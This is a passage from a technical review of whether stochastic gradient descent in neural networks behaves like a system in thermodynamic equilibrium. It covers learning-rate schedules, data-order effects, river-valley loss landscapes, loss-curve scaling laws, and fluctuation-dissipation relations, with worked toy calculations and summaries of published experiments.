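SGLD adds Gaussian noise to sample a posterior, but the batch noise remains and makes the samples slightly wrong. Adhikari and colleagues propose an alternative, SGWORLD, in which the batch noise largely cancels. It runs one reshuffled epoch, adds a whole epoch's worth of Gaussian noise at the end and then corrects for the drift caused by treating the epoch as a single step. The variance of the remaining batch noise scales as η⁴, compared with η² for SGLD. In both methods, the variance of the added noise scales as η.

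In a regression problem with three weights and a known posterior, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the samples and the posterior fell as η⁶ for SGWORLD with the correction and as η² for SGLD. Without the correction, SGWORLD was only slightly better than SGLD. The researchers do not yet have an efficient way to calculate the correction for large networks.

The η⁶ result comes from continuous-time equations, which leave out the error from taking finite steps. With one weight, let h be the curvature of the total loss, so that the posterior variance is 1/h. A corrected epoch multiplies θ by 1 − ηMh and adds noise with variance 2ηM. Even with no batch noise at all, the stationary variance is

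1/(h(1 − ηMh/2))

The relative error is proportional to η, so the divergence is proportional to η². SGWORLD removes most of the batch noise, but the actual algorithm would need a more accurate update to achieve the η⁶ rate.

### One pass over fresh data

Training on each example only once does not by itself rule out equilibrium, because detailed balance is a condition on how the weights move. If the examples are independent and the learning rate is fixed, the probability of moving from one setting of the weights to another is the same at every step. The weights then follow a time-homogeneous Markov chain, which may or may not satisfy detailed balance. In the toy case, that depends on whether x is Gaussian or two-valued, not on whether the examples are fresh or stored.

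A shuffled pass over a finite collection of text can count as reshuffling or as independent sampling, depending on which loss the noise is measured against. The noise relative to the average loss on that collection sums to nearly zero over the pass, as in any epoch. If the collection is itself a random sample from a much larger population, its examples are also independent draws from that population, and the noise does not cancel relative to the population loss, which measures performance on new data. Changing the mix of data on a schedule would make the chain depend on time, as would lowering the learning rate during the pass.

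Gradient noise disappears once a large network fits every stored example, but it can persist in one-pass training because new text continually contains words that no model could predict with certainty. The noise can still fade in a single pass if the data follow an exact rule that the network can learn.

The pass may also end before the weights settle. A run on 10 billion tokens with 1 million tokens per batch has 10,000 steps. At a learning rate of η = 0.1, it takes about 100,000 steps for the starting point to stop mattering much along a direction with a curvature of 0.0001. The run may therefore never come near a stationary state, even if one exists in theory.

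SGD also has no fixed posterior to sample, because the set of examples it has seen grows at every step. In the toy case with Gaussian data of variance 1, the weight estimates the mean of the data. With a flat prior, the posterior variance is 0.001 after 1,000 examples and keeps falling as more arrive. At η = 0.1, the variance of the SGD weight stays at 0.053, which is as precise as an average of 19 examples.

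The order of the data also affects the weights SGD produces, whereas a posterior for independent examples is the same in any order. In the toy case, the latest example contributes 0.1x to the weight, but one from 20 steps earlier contributes 0.012x.

### Traces of order in language models

Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, measure this dependence on timing in larger networks. They ask how much the final loss on a test example would change if one training example had been missing at step s. For a run of T steps, the approximate answer is

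η ∇L_testᵀ (I − ηH_{T−1}) ⋯ (I − ηH_{s+1}) ∇ℓ_s

where ∇ℓ_s is the gradient of the missing example at step s, ∇L_test is the gradient of the test loss at the end of training, and each H is the Hessian of a later batch. Every later step multiplies the example's effect by 1 − ηh in a direction with curvature h. The effect therefore fades quickly in steep directions and can last for the whole run in flat ones. Later examples with similar content reduce it further.

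Wang and colleagues trained Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million weights, on 1% of the Pile, a large text collection. Estimated influence was high for examples seen in a short period at the start, low for those seen over a long stretch afterwards, and higher again for those seen towards the end, so influence does not simply rise with recency.

In a separate experiment that supports this picture, choosing better batches only during the early and late periods, less than half of training, helped about as much as choosing them throughout. Choosing them only in the first 4% gave about half the benefit. The early examples probably matter because they affect which region of weight space the model enters, which a theory of fluctuations around a single minimum cannot describe. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) likewise found, in a toy model, that removing the same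 example at different times had different effects, and that the critical time depended on which other example the model was learning.

Finished models retain traces of the order in which they saw their training data. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, compared the probabilities that language models assigned to their training texts with the order in which the models had seen them. Later texts tended to get higher probabilities. The effect was too noisy to date a single text but clear across many. They tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models with 1 billion to 12 billion weights. In all but six cases, a correlation this strong had at most about a one in 100 million probability of arising by chance. The developers had shuffled the data, so a difference in content between early and late texts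 cannot explain the result. *Fresh in memory* (2025) reports that language models' activations also encode how recently training covered something, and that a linear function can read this out.

Such recency effects are evidence against treating these models as samples from a posterior, which would not depend on the order of the examples. They don't show that there is a probability current, because the toy chain with Gaussian data also gives most weight to the latest examples and satisfies detailed balance exactly.

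Forgetting can be more severe when the order isn't random. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) compares ordered and shuffled fine-tuning of a 3-billion-weight Llama model on solutions to coding problems. Both orderings fitted the current batch about equally well. On earlier batches, the loss kept falling with shuffled data, but with ordered data it levelled off and then rose slowly. If the solutions change systematically along the sequence, the loss that SGD descends changes too, so the weights have no fixed stationary distribution to approach.

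## Is a learning-rate schedule ever slow enough to be quasi-static?

Changing the learning rate, like changing the data, moves the stationary state that the weights approach. Almost every training run lowers its learning rate at some point. Such a schedule can be quasi-static only if an equilibrium exists at every learning rate, which depends on how the noise aligns with the curvature. The learning rate must also change slowly enough for the weights to stay close to equilibrium, which depends on how quickly they settle.

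### A test for one direction

The following is a calculation for a bowl-shaped valley, not a measurement. In a direction with curvature h, each step multiplies the average distance from the minimum by 1 − ηh, so the weights forget their starting point in about 1/(ηh) steps. The variance settles in half that time, because it depends on the squared distance. To keep up, the weights need η to change by only a small fraction of itself over 1/(2ηh) steps. That fraction is

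|dη/dk| / (2hη²)

where |dη/dk| is the drop in the learning rate per step. Because η appears squared, a steady decline gets harder to follow as it goes on. Each drop is a larger share of what remains, and the weights also need more steps to respond.

A linear decay from η₀ to zero over K steps lowers the rate by η₀/K at each step. When a fraction f of the schedule remains, η = fη₀ and the ratio above is 1/(2η₀hKf²). It reaches 1, and the direction falls out of step, at

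f = 1/√(2η₀hK)

The table gives this fraction for η₀ = 0.1 and K = 10,000. The last column comes from solving the quadratic model over the whole decay, starting from the stationary variance at η₀. A perfectly quasi-static decay would end with zero variance.

| Curvature h | Share of the schedule left when the direction falls out of step | Final variance as a share of its starting value |
|---|---|---|
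| 1 | 2% | 3% |
| 0.01 | 22% | 28% |
| 0.001 | 71% | 75% |

The steep direction follows the schedule almost to the end, while the flattest one hardly responds to it. The flattest direction also takes about 10,000 steps to settle at η₀, so in a short run it would not yet be stationary when the decay began.

A slower schedule helps but takes more steps. The most efficient schedule keeps the ratio constant, which means that 1/η grows by the same amount at every step. Lowering η from 0.1 to 0.01 this way, while keeping the variance within 10% of its stationary value, takes about 500/h steps, which is 500 for h = 1 and 500,000 for h = 0.001. A schedule that ends at exactly zero eventually stops being quasi-static in every direction, because the settling time becomes infinite.

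### Annealing

Metalworkers anneal steel by heating it and letting it cool slowly, which gives the atoms time to settle into a low-energy arrangement. Simulated annealing imitates this by running a sampler, such as the Metropolis algorithm, at a gradually falling temperature. *Don't Decay the Learning Rate, Increase the Batch Size* (Smith, Kindermans and colleagues, 2017) compares learning-rate decay to simulated annealing, since a lower η means less noise. Slow cooling helps a physical system reach its global minimum, but the global minimum of a training loss may be sharp. The paper suggests this could be why researchers had moved from gradual schedules to faster ones, such as sudden drops.

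If the temperature is all that matters, raising the batch size should work as well as lowering the learning rate. Smith and colleagues tested this and, according to *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and colleagues, 2018), found that raising the batch size by some factor had the same effect on training as lowering the learning rate by that factor, as long as the batches were small.

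This is good evidence for scaling with η/B but not for annealing. A direction with curvature h takes about 1/(ηh) steps to settle, which is B/(ηh) examples. Either cutting η to a fifth or raising B fivefold multiplies that number by five. The two runs should therefore match after the same number of examples, whether the weights follow the schedule closely or lag far behind it.

McCandlish and colleagues observed in passing that when they lowered the learning rate by some factor, the gradient noise scale often grew by roughly the same factor. This bears more directly on tracking, because the quadratic model predicts it for settled weights, whose average squared gradient is proportional to η. But most of that squared gradient comes from steep directions, so the observation isn't evidence that flat directions had settled too.

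### Barriers and exponential times

Reaching the Gibbs distribution over a whole landscape is harder than settling within one valley, because the weights also have to cross the barriers between valleys often enough to visit each in the right proportion. Shi, Su and Jordan analysed this in *On Learning Rates and Schrödinger Operators* (2020), using the stochastic differential equation with constant isotropic noise, and found that the convergence time is exponential in 1/η. Li, Lyu and Arora describe this time as far beyond a normal training budget in *Reconciling Modern Deep Learning with Traditional Optimization Analyses* (2020).

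The Arrhenius law gives the same dependence, since T is proportional to η. For a barrier of 0.02 at T = 0.0015625, the unrounded temperature from the earlier examples, the crossing time contains a factor of about 360,000. Halving the learning rate squares that factor, to about 130 billion. To stay in global equilibrium, a schedule would have to allow time for these crossings at every temperature, so T could fall only about as fast as ΔL/log t, where ΔL is the barrier height and t the time elapsed, which is slower than any practical schedule.

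Li, Lyu and Arora point to signs that real networks do not settle even locally. Averaging the weights from different epochs of one run lowers the test loss, and still does so when training lasts ten times as long as usual. Averaging the weights of runs with different starting points does not help, so each run stays in a region that depends on where it began. The distance between the weights at two epochs of the same run keeps growing with the gap between them. If the weights were fluctuating around a single minimum, that distance would level off.

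### Fast equilibrium in the predictions

Accuracy, however, levelled off much sooner than the weights did. Li, Lyu and Arora therefore proposed the Fast Equilibrium Conjecture for networks with normalisation layers and weight decay. It holds that the distribution of a network's predictions stops depending on the starting point after a number of steps proportional to 1/(ηP), where P is the weight-decay coefficient. "Equilibrium" here means only that the distribution of predictions has settled and no longer depends on the past, which does not require detailed balance.

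The balance between gradient noise and weight decay sets the length r of the weight vector, as in the ideal gas law for weights. Each step turns the vector through an angle proportional to η/r², and the length reaches its balance after a few multiples of 1/(4ηP) steps. With a learning rate of η = 0.1 and weight decay of P = 0.0005, 1/(4ηP) is 5,000 steps, or about 13 epochs of CIFAR-10 at a batch size of 128.

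This accounts for a familiar pattern in image training. When η drops tenfold, the turning angle immediately drops tenfold too. The vector then slowly shrinks until the angle has risen to about a third of its old value, and the error rises meanwhile. After the last drop, developers usually stop training before the error rises, deliberately keeping a state that has not settled.

Li, Lyu and Arora tested the conjecture by giving networks different histories and then identical settings. They trained a small network on handwritten digits 500 times under each of three schedules. One kept η and P constant, another started with η four times as high and halved it every 40 epochs, and the third did the same with P. From epoch 81 the product ηP was the same in all three, and their average training and test errors were almost the same. The errors still matched after a switch to a low learning rate with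 no weight decay.

They also compared how often each test image received each label under the different schedules. The measured difference shrank as they included more runs. Even identical distributions show some difference when the number of runs is finite, so the shrinking difference supports the conjecture but does not rule out a small real effect.

The researchers trained a residual network on CIFAR-10 under five random schedules for 500 epochs, then continued all five runs with the same settings. Accuracy and weight length converged across the runs, and all five reached a best test accuracy of about 95% after a final drop in the learning rate. The result was the same with a second architecture and on CIFAR-100. To measure the settling time, the researchers disturbed settled networks by dividing η by ten and multiplying P by ten, which leaves ηP unchanged. The recovery time was almost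 proportional to 1/(ηP).

These findings are compatible with the exponential times of Shi, Su and Jordan, because a run can stay in one region of weight space forever and still make typical predictions if the regions other runs reach produce similar predictions. The experiments support a loss of memory only in the predictions, and only for networks with normalisation and weight decay after hundreds of epochs. Most language models train under very different conditions.

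### Warmup–stable–decay and the river valley

A common schedule for language models is warmup–stable–decay (WSD), which DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 used. The learning rate climbs from zero over a few thousand steps, stays constant for most of the run and then falls quickly, typically over the last 10% to 20%. The older cosine schedule lowers the rate gradually throughout the run, so the developer has to choose its length in advance. During WSD's stable phase, the loss stays higher than under cosine, but it drops sharply once the decay begins and often ends lower.

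*Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) explains this curve with a "river valley" loss landscape. The simplest case is the loss ½γx² − y, which has steep sides in the x-direction and a floor that slopes gently down in the y-direction. Noise bounces the weights between the sides, which adds a loss proportional to η. The weights also drift along the floor at a speed proportional to η. A high learning rate therefore makes fast progress along the floor, but the loss from the bouncing hides this progress until the decay phase damps the bouncing.

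Their proof for SGD assumes that the river is straight and that the noise is Gaussian, equally strong in every direction across the valley and absent along the river. Under these assumptions, only the position across the valley can be stationary. The position along the river keeps changing as long as training continues, so a slower schedule would not make the whole process quasi-static.

Wen and colleagues looked for the valley in a real model by training a GPT-2 with 124 million weights and measuring the loss along the straight line between its weights at 20 billion and 25 billion tokens. With a constant learning rate, the loss dipped in the middle, as it would between two points on opposite slopes of a valley. When they lowered the rate over the same stretch, the loss fell smoothly from one end to the other. These results fit the valley picture, but a plain bowl would also produce the dip,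 because the midpoint of two independent fluctuations is closer to the minimum on average.

They trace the valley to differences in how predictable words are. In their toy language, the model has to predict an inhabitant's name from a city. At the best fit, the total curvature of a city's part of the loss is 1 − Σp², where the p are the probabilities of its names. A city with two equally common names has a curvature of 0.5. If one name covers 99% of the people, the curvature is about 0.02, so the weights for that city take 25 times as many steps to settle. Predictable facts form the river and ambiguous choices form the hillsides. The model mostly learned the predictable names in the stable phase and improved on the uncertain ones in the decay phase.

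### Neural Thermodynamic Laws

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training*, build a thermal theory on the river-valley picture of the loss. They write the loss as c(y) + ½a(y)x², where y is the position along the river, x is the displacement across the valley, c(y) is the height of the river and a(y) is the curvature of the valley. They assume that x settles quickly while y drifts slowly, much as gas molecules settle while a piston moves. If the assumption holds, the motion in x is quasi-static, though the motion in y may not be.

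For a fixed learning rate η, the theory gives each valley direction an average extra loss of ησ²/4, where σ² is the gradient noise variance. The curvature cancels, as in equipartition, but only if the noise is equal in all directions. After a sudden drop in the rate to η_B, the extra loss should approach its new value exponentially, as exp(−2aη_B k), where a is the curvature and k is the number of steps since the drop. The noise also pushes the weights towards wider parts of the valley, an effect Liu and colleagues call an entropic force. Where the valley narrows downriver, this force can slow progress or even reverse it.

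They then ask how to cool a valley direction as quickly as possible. Choosing the learning rate that minimises the variance at each step gives, for small steps,

η_k = η / (2 + ηak)

so the rate halves at once and then falls roughly as 1/k. Wen and colleagues use the same formula in their proof for the decay phase. In a simulated bowl with 10,000 identical directions, no other starting fraction or decay time that Liu and colleagues tried did better.

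This optimal schedule is not quasi-static. Inserting it into the equations shows that the variance is always about twice the stationary value for the current learning rate. A decay slow enough to stay near equilibrium would reduce the variance more slowly. The schedule is also optimal for only one curvature. In the long run, a direction with ten times that curvature stays within about 5% of its stationary variance, while in a direction with a tenth of it, the ratio of the variance to its stationary value keeps growing.

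Liu and colleagues tested the theory on GPT-2 with 124 million weights. Each run had 2,000 steps of warm-up, 7,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.0006, and 1,000 steps of decay to a final rate η_min. Over the higher values of η_min, the final validation loss rose linearly, as 3.145 + 110η_min. From the slope, they estimate that about 5 million directions, or 4% of the total, belong to the valley. The estimate treats Adam as sign descent without momentum and assigns every valley direction the same noise, so it is rough at best.

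The theory predicts the straight line for directions that keep up with the schedule. But the line is not evidence that their stationary state is an equilibrium, because in a quadratic valley the average loss is proportional to η with or without a circulating current. Below a final rate of about 0.00005, the loss stopped following the line and rose again. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the rate decaying too fast for the dynamics in the valley to keep up. They found little sign of this lag when the decay lasted at least 3,000 steps.

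### Accounts that need no equilibrium

The loss can drop sharply during the decay phase without any noise, even though the drop looks like cooling. For example, gradient descent on the loss |θ| with a fixed learning rate η eventually alternates between two points on either side of zero. The losses at these points add up to η, so the average loss is η/2 and falls as soon as the learning rate does. Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling*, saw the same kind of drop under a WSD schedule when they ran gradient descent on a similar problem with two weights.

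Their main tool is an upper bound on the final loss of SGD for any convex loss, meaning one shaped so that a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below it. The bound needs no assumption about a stationary state. It depends on the learning rates, the distance D from the start to the minimum, and a limit G on the typical size of the gradients. With a constant learning rate, tuned for a run of K steps, the bound is

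(DG/√K) · √(1 + 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(K − 1))

The sum grows like log K, and a final decay removes this growth. For 10,000 steps, the factor multiplying DG/√K is about 3.3 at a constant rate, 2.2 with a linear decay over the last fifth of the run and 2.0 with a linear decay throughout. When Schaipp and colleagues plotted the bound over training, it had the same sharp drop as the loss curves of real language models. The drop was clear only if the gradients did not shrink towards zero, and either noise or kinks in the loss can keep them from shrinking.

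Schaipp and colleagues used the bound to choose schedules for Llama-type models with 124 million and 210 million weights. When they extended a run from 50,000 to 100,000 steps, they cut the stable learning rate to 0.525 times its old value, as the theory prescribed. This lowered the final loss by about 0.01, as much as about 6,000 extra steps at a constant rate would have. They cannot explain why a convex theory of SGD works for non-convex networks trained with AdamW. Still, the result shows that we cannot infer from the shape of a loss curve alone that the weights are in a heat bath.

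A second group of theories keeps the noise but drops the assumption of fast settling. Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*, began with language models whose learning rate dropped once, from one constant value to another. The resulting reduction in loss took far longer than an exponential fit predicted. A power law fitted better, and an exponent of 0.4 worked well across their experiments. With an exponential, 90% of the adjustment takes 2.3 time constants and 99% takes 4.6. With this power law, the same shares take about 300 and 100,000 units of its time scale, so the loss never settles for practical purposes.

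The full formula of Luo and colleagues starts from the loss at a constant learning rate, which falls as a power of the sum of all learning rates so far. It subtracts a contribution for every past reduction in the rate, which grows towards its final value as a power law. They fitted the formula to three training runs for each of three Llama-2 models, with 25 million to 400 million weights. It predicted the loss curves of unseen schedules, including runs three times as long, with an average error of 0.004 to 0.005.

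Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression*, derive a similar law for one-pass SGD on a regression problem whose curvatures fall off as a power of their rank, the j-th being j^(−β). As the measure of time t they use the sum of the learning rates, because the drift covers the same distance for the same sum. Apart from a term for limited model size, the loss above its minimum is then roughly

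(1 + t)^(−s) + ∫₀ᵗ (1 + t − z)^(−(2 − 1/β)) n(z) γ(z) dz

The first term is the loss that would remain under full-batch training, and s is larger for easier tasks. The integral adds up the noise injected at each earlier time z, where γ = η/B and n(z) measures how noisy the examples were then. The factor in front of n(z), the forgetting kernel, measures how much of that noise remains at time t.

In each direction, the noise left over after a drop in the learning rate decays exponentially, as e^(−2ht). Summed over many directions with widely spread curvatures, these exponentials produce a power law, t^(−(1 − 1/β)). The exponent of 0.4 found by Luo and colleagues would correspond to a β of about 1.7. The noise in this model is roughly proportional to the curvature, so circulating currents can only be small. The model departs from the quasi-static ideal mainly because its flat directions relax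 slowly.

The exponential relaxation in Neural Thermodynamic Laws is therefore correct for a single curvature but fails for a real mixture of curvatures. Luo and colleagues reach the same conclusion from a quadratic model, which reproduces most of their law but not how the speed of adjustment depends on the new learning rate. They suspect that changing the learning rate also changes the local loss landscape, as happens at the edge of stability. Shengding Hu and colleagues found that the curvature rises during the decay phase of a WSD schedule.

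These theories also explain why it helps to decay the learning rate late. A high learning rate makes t grow quickly, which speeds up both learning and the fading of old noise. Only the noise injected near the end has no time to fade. For hard tasks, *Optimal Learning Rate Schedules under Functional Scaling Laws* (2026) derives a schedule that stays at the highest stable rate and then decays, with the decay taking up a smaller fraction of longer runs. With β = 4 and s = 0.5, a run 100 times as long would need about half the fraction. *Scaling Laws of SignSGD in Linear Regression* (2026), a related analysis of sign-based SGD, finds that adding a warm-up to such schedules does not change its loss bound.

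In a test on a language model with a billion weights, Li, Chen and colleagues fitted their law to one run and used the fitted law to compute the best schedule. That schedule resembled WSD, with a final rate far below the usual tenth of the peak, and it beat the cosine, WSD and step schedules they compared it with. Liu and colleagues found the lowest loss at a higher final rate, about 8% of the peak. This may be because their decay phase lasted only 1,000 steps, which gave the weights little time to respond to very low rates.

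### Do runs that end at the same learning rate end in the same state?

If training were quasi-static, the final learning rate would determine the distribution of the weights, and the earlier schedule would not matter. In a nearly direct test of this, Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2 models at stable learning rates of 0.0003, 0.0006 and 0.0012 for different lengths of time, then brought all of them to 0.0006 over 3,000 steps. The final losses differed widely, but they fell roughly on a single curve when plotted against the sum of the learning rates over all training steps. If the loss landscape is pictured as a river valley, the current rate sets the model's height above the river, while the sum sets how far downriver it has moved.

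The match was not perfect. Among runs with the same sum, those with a lower stable rate ended with slightly lower losses, which Liu and colleagues interpret as a sign that the valley narrows downstream. Luo and colleagues also found that runs with equal sums have similar losses, but the differences were too large to ignore, and in their law they attribute them to when the rate was reduced. Reducing the rate lowers the loss roughly in proportion to the size of the reduction. In their experiments, however, the length and shape of the earlier schedule had little effect on how the loss responded to a later reduction.

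The loss of memory that Li, Lyu and Arora saw in image networks probably happens too late to help in the runs by Luo and colleagues. Those runs used a peak learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, so 1/(ηP) is about 33,000 steps. Most of them lasted 24,000 steps or fewer, and the learning rate was below its peak for much of that time.

Raising the learning rate again gives another test, because reversing the settings should undo a quasi-static change. Earlier work had found that performance drops substantially when training resumes at a high rate after a full cosine schedule. Wen and colleagues did not see this drop after the short decay of a WSD run. Their WSD-S schedule therefore decays the rate briefly to produce a usable model, then returns directly to the high rate. On models with 100 million to 1.2 billion weights, it gave a lower loss than standard WSD for the same computation,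 because standard WSD returns to the weights from before each decay and discards the progress made during it.

Both kinds of run return to the same high learning rate but behave differently afterwards, so the learning rate alone does not describe the state of the model. Wen and colleagues suggest that a cosine schedule's long period at low rates does hidden damage that makes the model harder to train further. The quadratic model partly explains why a short decay is easier to reverse. The parameters adjust along steep directions during the decay and again when the rate goes back up, but they barely move along flat directions in the meantime.

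## Which exact relations hold without equilibrium?

Once the distribution of the weights stops changing, the average of any function of the weights is the same before and after a step. Each function therefore gives an exact relation between quantities measurable during training, and this relation holds whether or not a probability current circulates. *Fluctuation-dissipation relations for stochastic gradient descent* (Yaida, 2018) derives several such relations directly from SGD's discrete steps.

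### The squared length of the weights

The simplest useful choice is |θ|². With g_B for the batch gradient, one step changes it to

|θ − ηg_B|² = |θ|² − 2η θ·g_B + η²|g_B|²

In a stationary state the average of |θ|² stays the same, so the last two terms cancel on average. With independent batches, the average of g_B at given weights is ∇L, and therefore

⟨θ·∇L⟩ = (η/2)⟨|g_B|²⟩

where the angle brackets stand for the average over the stationary state and the choice of batch. The left side measures how strongly the loss pulls the weights inwards, and the right side how strongly the steps spread them outwards.

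In the toy case with η = 0.1, the update is θ → 0.9θ ± 0.1 and the full gradient is θ. The left side is the variance, 0.053. The batch gradient is θ − 1 or θ + 1, so its average square is 1.053, and the right side is 0.05 × 1.053, which is also 0.053. The stochastic differential equation gives 0.05 because its noise term leaves out the full gradient's contribution to |g_B|². Yaida regards this omission as a substantive error in the continuous approach.

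The relation cannot detect equilibrium. The irreversible toy chain and its reversible counterpart with Gaussian data both satisfy it with the same numbers.

The relation requires a stationary state. A classifier trained on cross-entropy loss without weight decay may have none, because training keeps increasing its weights to make its predictions more confident. There can also be several stationary states. Yaida expects separate ones around different minima at low learning rates, and expects them to merge as the rate rises. The relation holds in each of them, so it applies even when the state that training reaches depends on the weights' earlier values.

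### Detecting stationarity during training

Yaida tested the relation on two small image classifiers with weight decay, a fully connected network for handwritten digits and a convolutional network for CIFAR-10 with momentum 0.9. With momentum, (1 + μ)|v|² replaces |g_B|², where v is the running sum of gradients. At a learning rate of 0.1, running averages of the relation's two sides converged within 100 epochs. They converged again after each cut in the learning rate, but took longer at lower rates.

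He then used the relation to set the learning rate automatically. At the end of each epoch, the program compares the two averages over the second half of the steps since the rate last changed. If they agree to within 1%, it lowers the rate by 10%. In tests without momentum, this reached about the same accuracy as a preset schedule that cut the rate tenfold every 100 epochs.

Waiting for the weights to settle before each reduction sounds quasi-static, but the program watches only one number. It uses θ·g_B in place of θ·∇L, because SGD computes the batch gradient anyway. Adding up the changes in |θ|² over T steps then gives, without momentum,

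average of θ·g_B − average of (η/2)|g_B|² = (|θ₀|² − |θ_T|²)/(2ηT)

The comparison therefore checks only whether the weight vector's length has stopped changing. Weights that drift along a valley at constant length would pass this check. Yaida cautions that the relation is necessary for stationarity but not sufficient.

Physicists use the name "fluctuation–dissipation theorem" for a different statement, which does require equilibrium. Under this theorem, a system's average response to a small push follows from its spontaneous fluctuations. In a quadratic valley, the theorem requires HS = D, even if each direction is allowed its own temperature. This is also the condition for zero current. In the earlier example with curvatures 1 and 3, the continuous version of Yaida's relation holds, with both sides equal to 2, but HS and D differ. *Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation-Dissipation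 Theorem Lead to Generalization* (2026) applies the physicists' theorem to SGD in linear regression without weight decay. It reports a change from equilibrium to non-equilibrium behaviour at the interpolation threshold, where the model becomes large enough to fit every training example.

### What the loss itself gives

Choosing the loss instead of |θ|² gives Yaida's second relation. In a quadratic valley it is

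⟨|∇L|²⟩ = (η/2)⟨g_Bᵀ H g_B⟩

and on other landscapes there are further terms in higher powers of η. A plot of the left side against η therefore shows where the quadratic approximation breaks down. For the digit network, the plot was straight up to a learning rate of about 0.01. For the CIFAR-10 network, it was already curved at around 0.001.

Itin measured where the extra terms come from. In a small residual network under plain SGD, the average squared gradient was 8% to 50% above the prediction of the continuous model, which includes only the noise part of g_B. Adding the full gradient's part made the prediction too high, and at moderate settings the measured value was 11% to 20% below it.

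Much of this gap came from how software computes the Hessian, H, for ReLU networks. A ReLU unit outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through, which puts a kink in its output at zero. Software computes H with each unit held on its current side of the kink, so it misses the effect of units that switch sides during a step. In the small network with ReLU units, this made the estimated curvature along a step 7% to 12% too high. In a more ordinary network with a trained output layer, the quadratic model overestimated the curvature about fourfold. With Softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, the discrepancy faded as the step became shorter.

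### Fluctuation theorems

The relations so far compare averages at single moments. Fluctuation theorems concern whole paths, through the entropy production σ = ln(P[path]/P[reversed path]). Averaging e^(−σ) over all paths gives

⟨e^(−σ)⟩ = Σ P[path] · P[reversed path]/P[path] = Σ P[reversed path] = 1

This is the integral fluctuation theorem. Because the exponential curve bends upwards, it implies that the average of σ cannot be negative. The detailed theorem follows from the fact that reversing a path changes the sign of σ. Every path with entropy production −σ is the reverse of one with σ and is e^(−σ) times as likely, so

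P(−σ)/P(σ) = e^(−σ)

On the ring with a clockwise rate of 2 and an anticlockwise rate of 1, two-thirds of jumps are clockwise, with σ = ln 2, and one-third are anticlockwise, with σ = −ln 2. The average of e^(−σ) is ⅔ · ½ + ⅓ · 2 = 1. Anticlockwise jumps are half as likely as clockwise ones, as the detailed theorem requires.

In this form, both theorems apply to a stationary state with fixed settings. If the distribution is still changing, the integral theorem still holds once σ includes an extra term, the logarithm of the ratio of the starting density to the final density. *Speed Limits for Deep Learning* (2023) defines entropy production this way.

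Both theorems also require every reversed path to be possible. SGD on a finite dataset usually violates this condition. In the toy chain, P[reversed path] is zero for every path that occurs, so the average of e^(−σ) is 0 instead of 1.

Adhikari and colleagues avoided the problem by calculating σ from the continuous model:

σ = Σ_k v(θ_k)ᵀ D⁻¹ (θ_{k+1} − θ_k)

Here v is the current divided by the density, calculated from the Hessian and noise covariance at the minimum. σ increases with each step along the circulating flow and decreases with each step against it. The formula assumes Gaussian noise, small steps, a quadratic valley and constant D. It also requires noise in every direction, so it does not apply to networks with more weights than training examples.

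Both of their test networks met that last condition. The seven-weight regression network had 200 training points, and the 490-weight digit classifier had 60,000. The researchers cut long runs of SGD with independent batches into paths of one to three steps. The average of e^(−σ) was within 0.02% of 1 for the regression network and within 2% for the digit classifier. They showed the detailed theorem only for the regression network, where the ratios agreed with e^(−σ) within the error bars.

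The integral result is weaker evidence of stationarity than it seems. In a quadratic valley with Gaussian noise, this σ satisfies ⟨e^(−σ)⟩ = 1 after a single step from any starting weights and at any learning rate, because v always points along the contours of the stationary density, which makes the exponents cancel. The close agreement is therefore evidence that the noise was nearly Gaussian and the valley nearly quadratic. The detailed theorem is a stronger check of stationarity because it depends on the weights having settled.

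The direct evidence of irreversibility was their area test, which covered 21 pairs of weights in the regression network and nearly 120,000 in the digit classifier. The net area per step for each pair closely matched the corresponding entry of

(η/2)(HS − SH)

which is zero for every pair if and only if there is no current.

### Why an entropy relation outlives the ideal gas law

The Maxwell-type relation for entropy in the ideal-gas theory of scale-invariant networks held to within about 3%, even though the theory assumed a constant noise level and real networks did not have one. Itin attributes this to a symmetry of the training algorithm.

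Multiplying the weights of a scale-invariant network by √α leaves its output unchanged and divides its gradient by √α. If we also multiply the learning rate η by α and divide the weight decay P by α, the decay factor 1 − ηP stays the same, and the gradient step becomes αη/√α = √α η times the original gradient. A run with these settings that starts from weights √α times as large and uses the same batches therefore has weights exactly √α times those of the original run at every step.

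The directions of the weight vectors then have the same distribution in both stationary states, while the lengths differ by √α. Stretching d − 1 dimensions by √α raises the entropy by ½(d − 1) log α. Since log η rises by log α and log P falls by the same amount,

∂S/∂log η − ∂S/∂log P = (d − 1)/2

The ideal-gas theory predicted this relation. It holds for any noise distribution and step length, and the noise level can depend on ηP in any way, so the relation is not evidence for equilibrium. It is also a limited check on the entropy estimates, because any error in them that depends only on ηP cancels.

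Itin confirmed the magnification in residual networks. At a fixed ηP, the squared length divided by η varied by at most 4.3% while η ranged over a factor of 100. However, runs with the same settings but different random seeds could differ by 3% to 10% in squared length. These runs may not have settled fully, or they may have reached different stationary states, and the relation compares only states that correspond under the rescaling.

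If the output layer is not scale-invariant, the map works only when that layer's learning rate and weight decay stay fixed. In a simulation with a trained output layer, changing all the learning rates together moved the coefficient from 30 to about 35. For Adam with weight decay, the right-hand side of the relation is d − 1 instead of (d − 1)/2, because the length of the weights is proportional to η.

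### The norm balance

The length of the weights obeys another exact relation. The gradient of a scale-invariant loss is at right angles to the weight vector, so each step shrinks the squared length r² by the factor (1 − ηP)² and then adds η²|g_B|². In a stationary state,

(2ηP − η²P²)⟨r²⟩ = η²⟨|g_B|²⟩

This is Yaida's first relation with weight decay included in the gradient. The ideal-gas formula omits the full gradient's part of |g_B|² and the small term η²P². In Itin's main network, the actual r² was 4% to 9% above the ideal-gas value at low ηP and 19% to 45% above it at high ηP. Across 114 runs of several networks and optimisers, the median measured ratio between the two sides of the exact balance for each run was 1.004.

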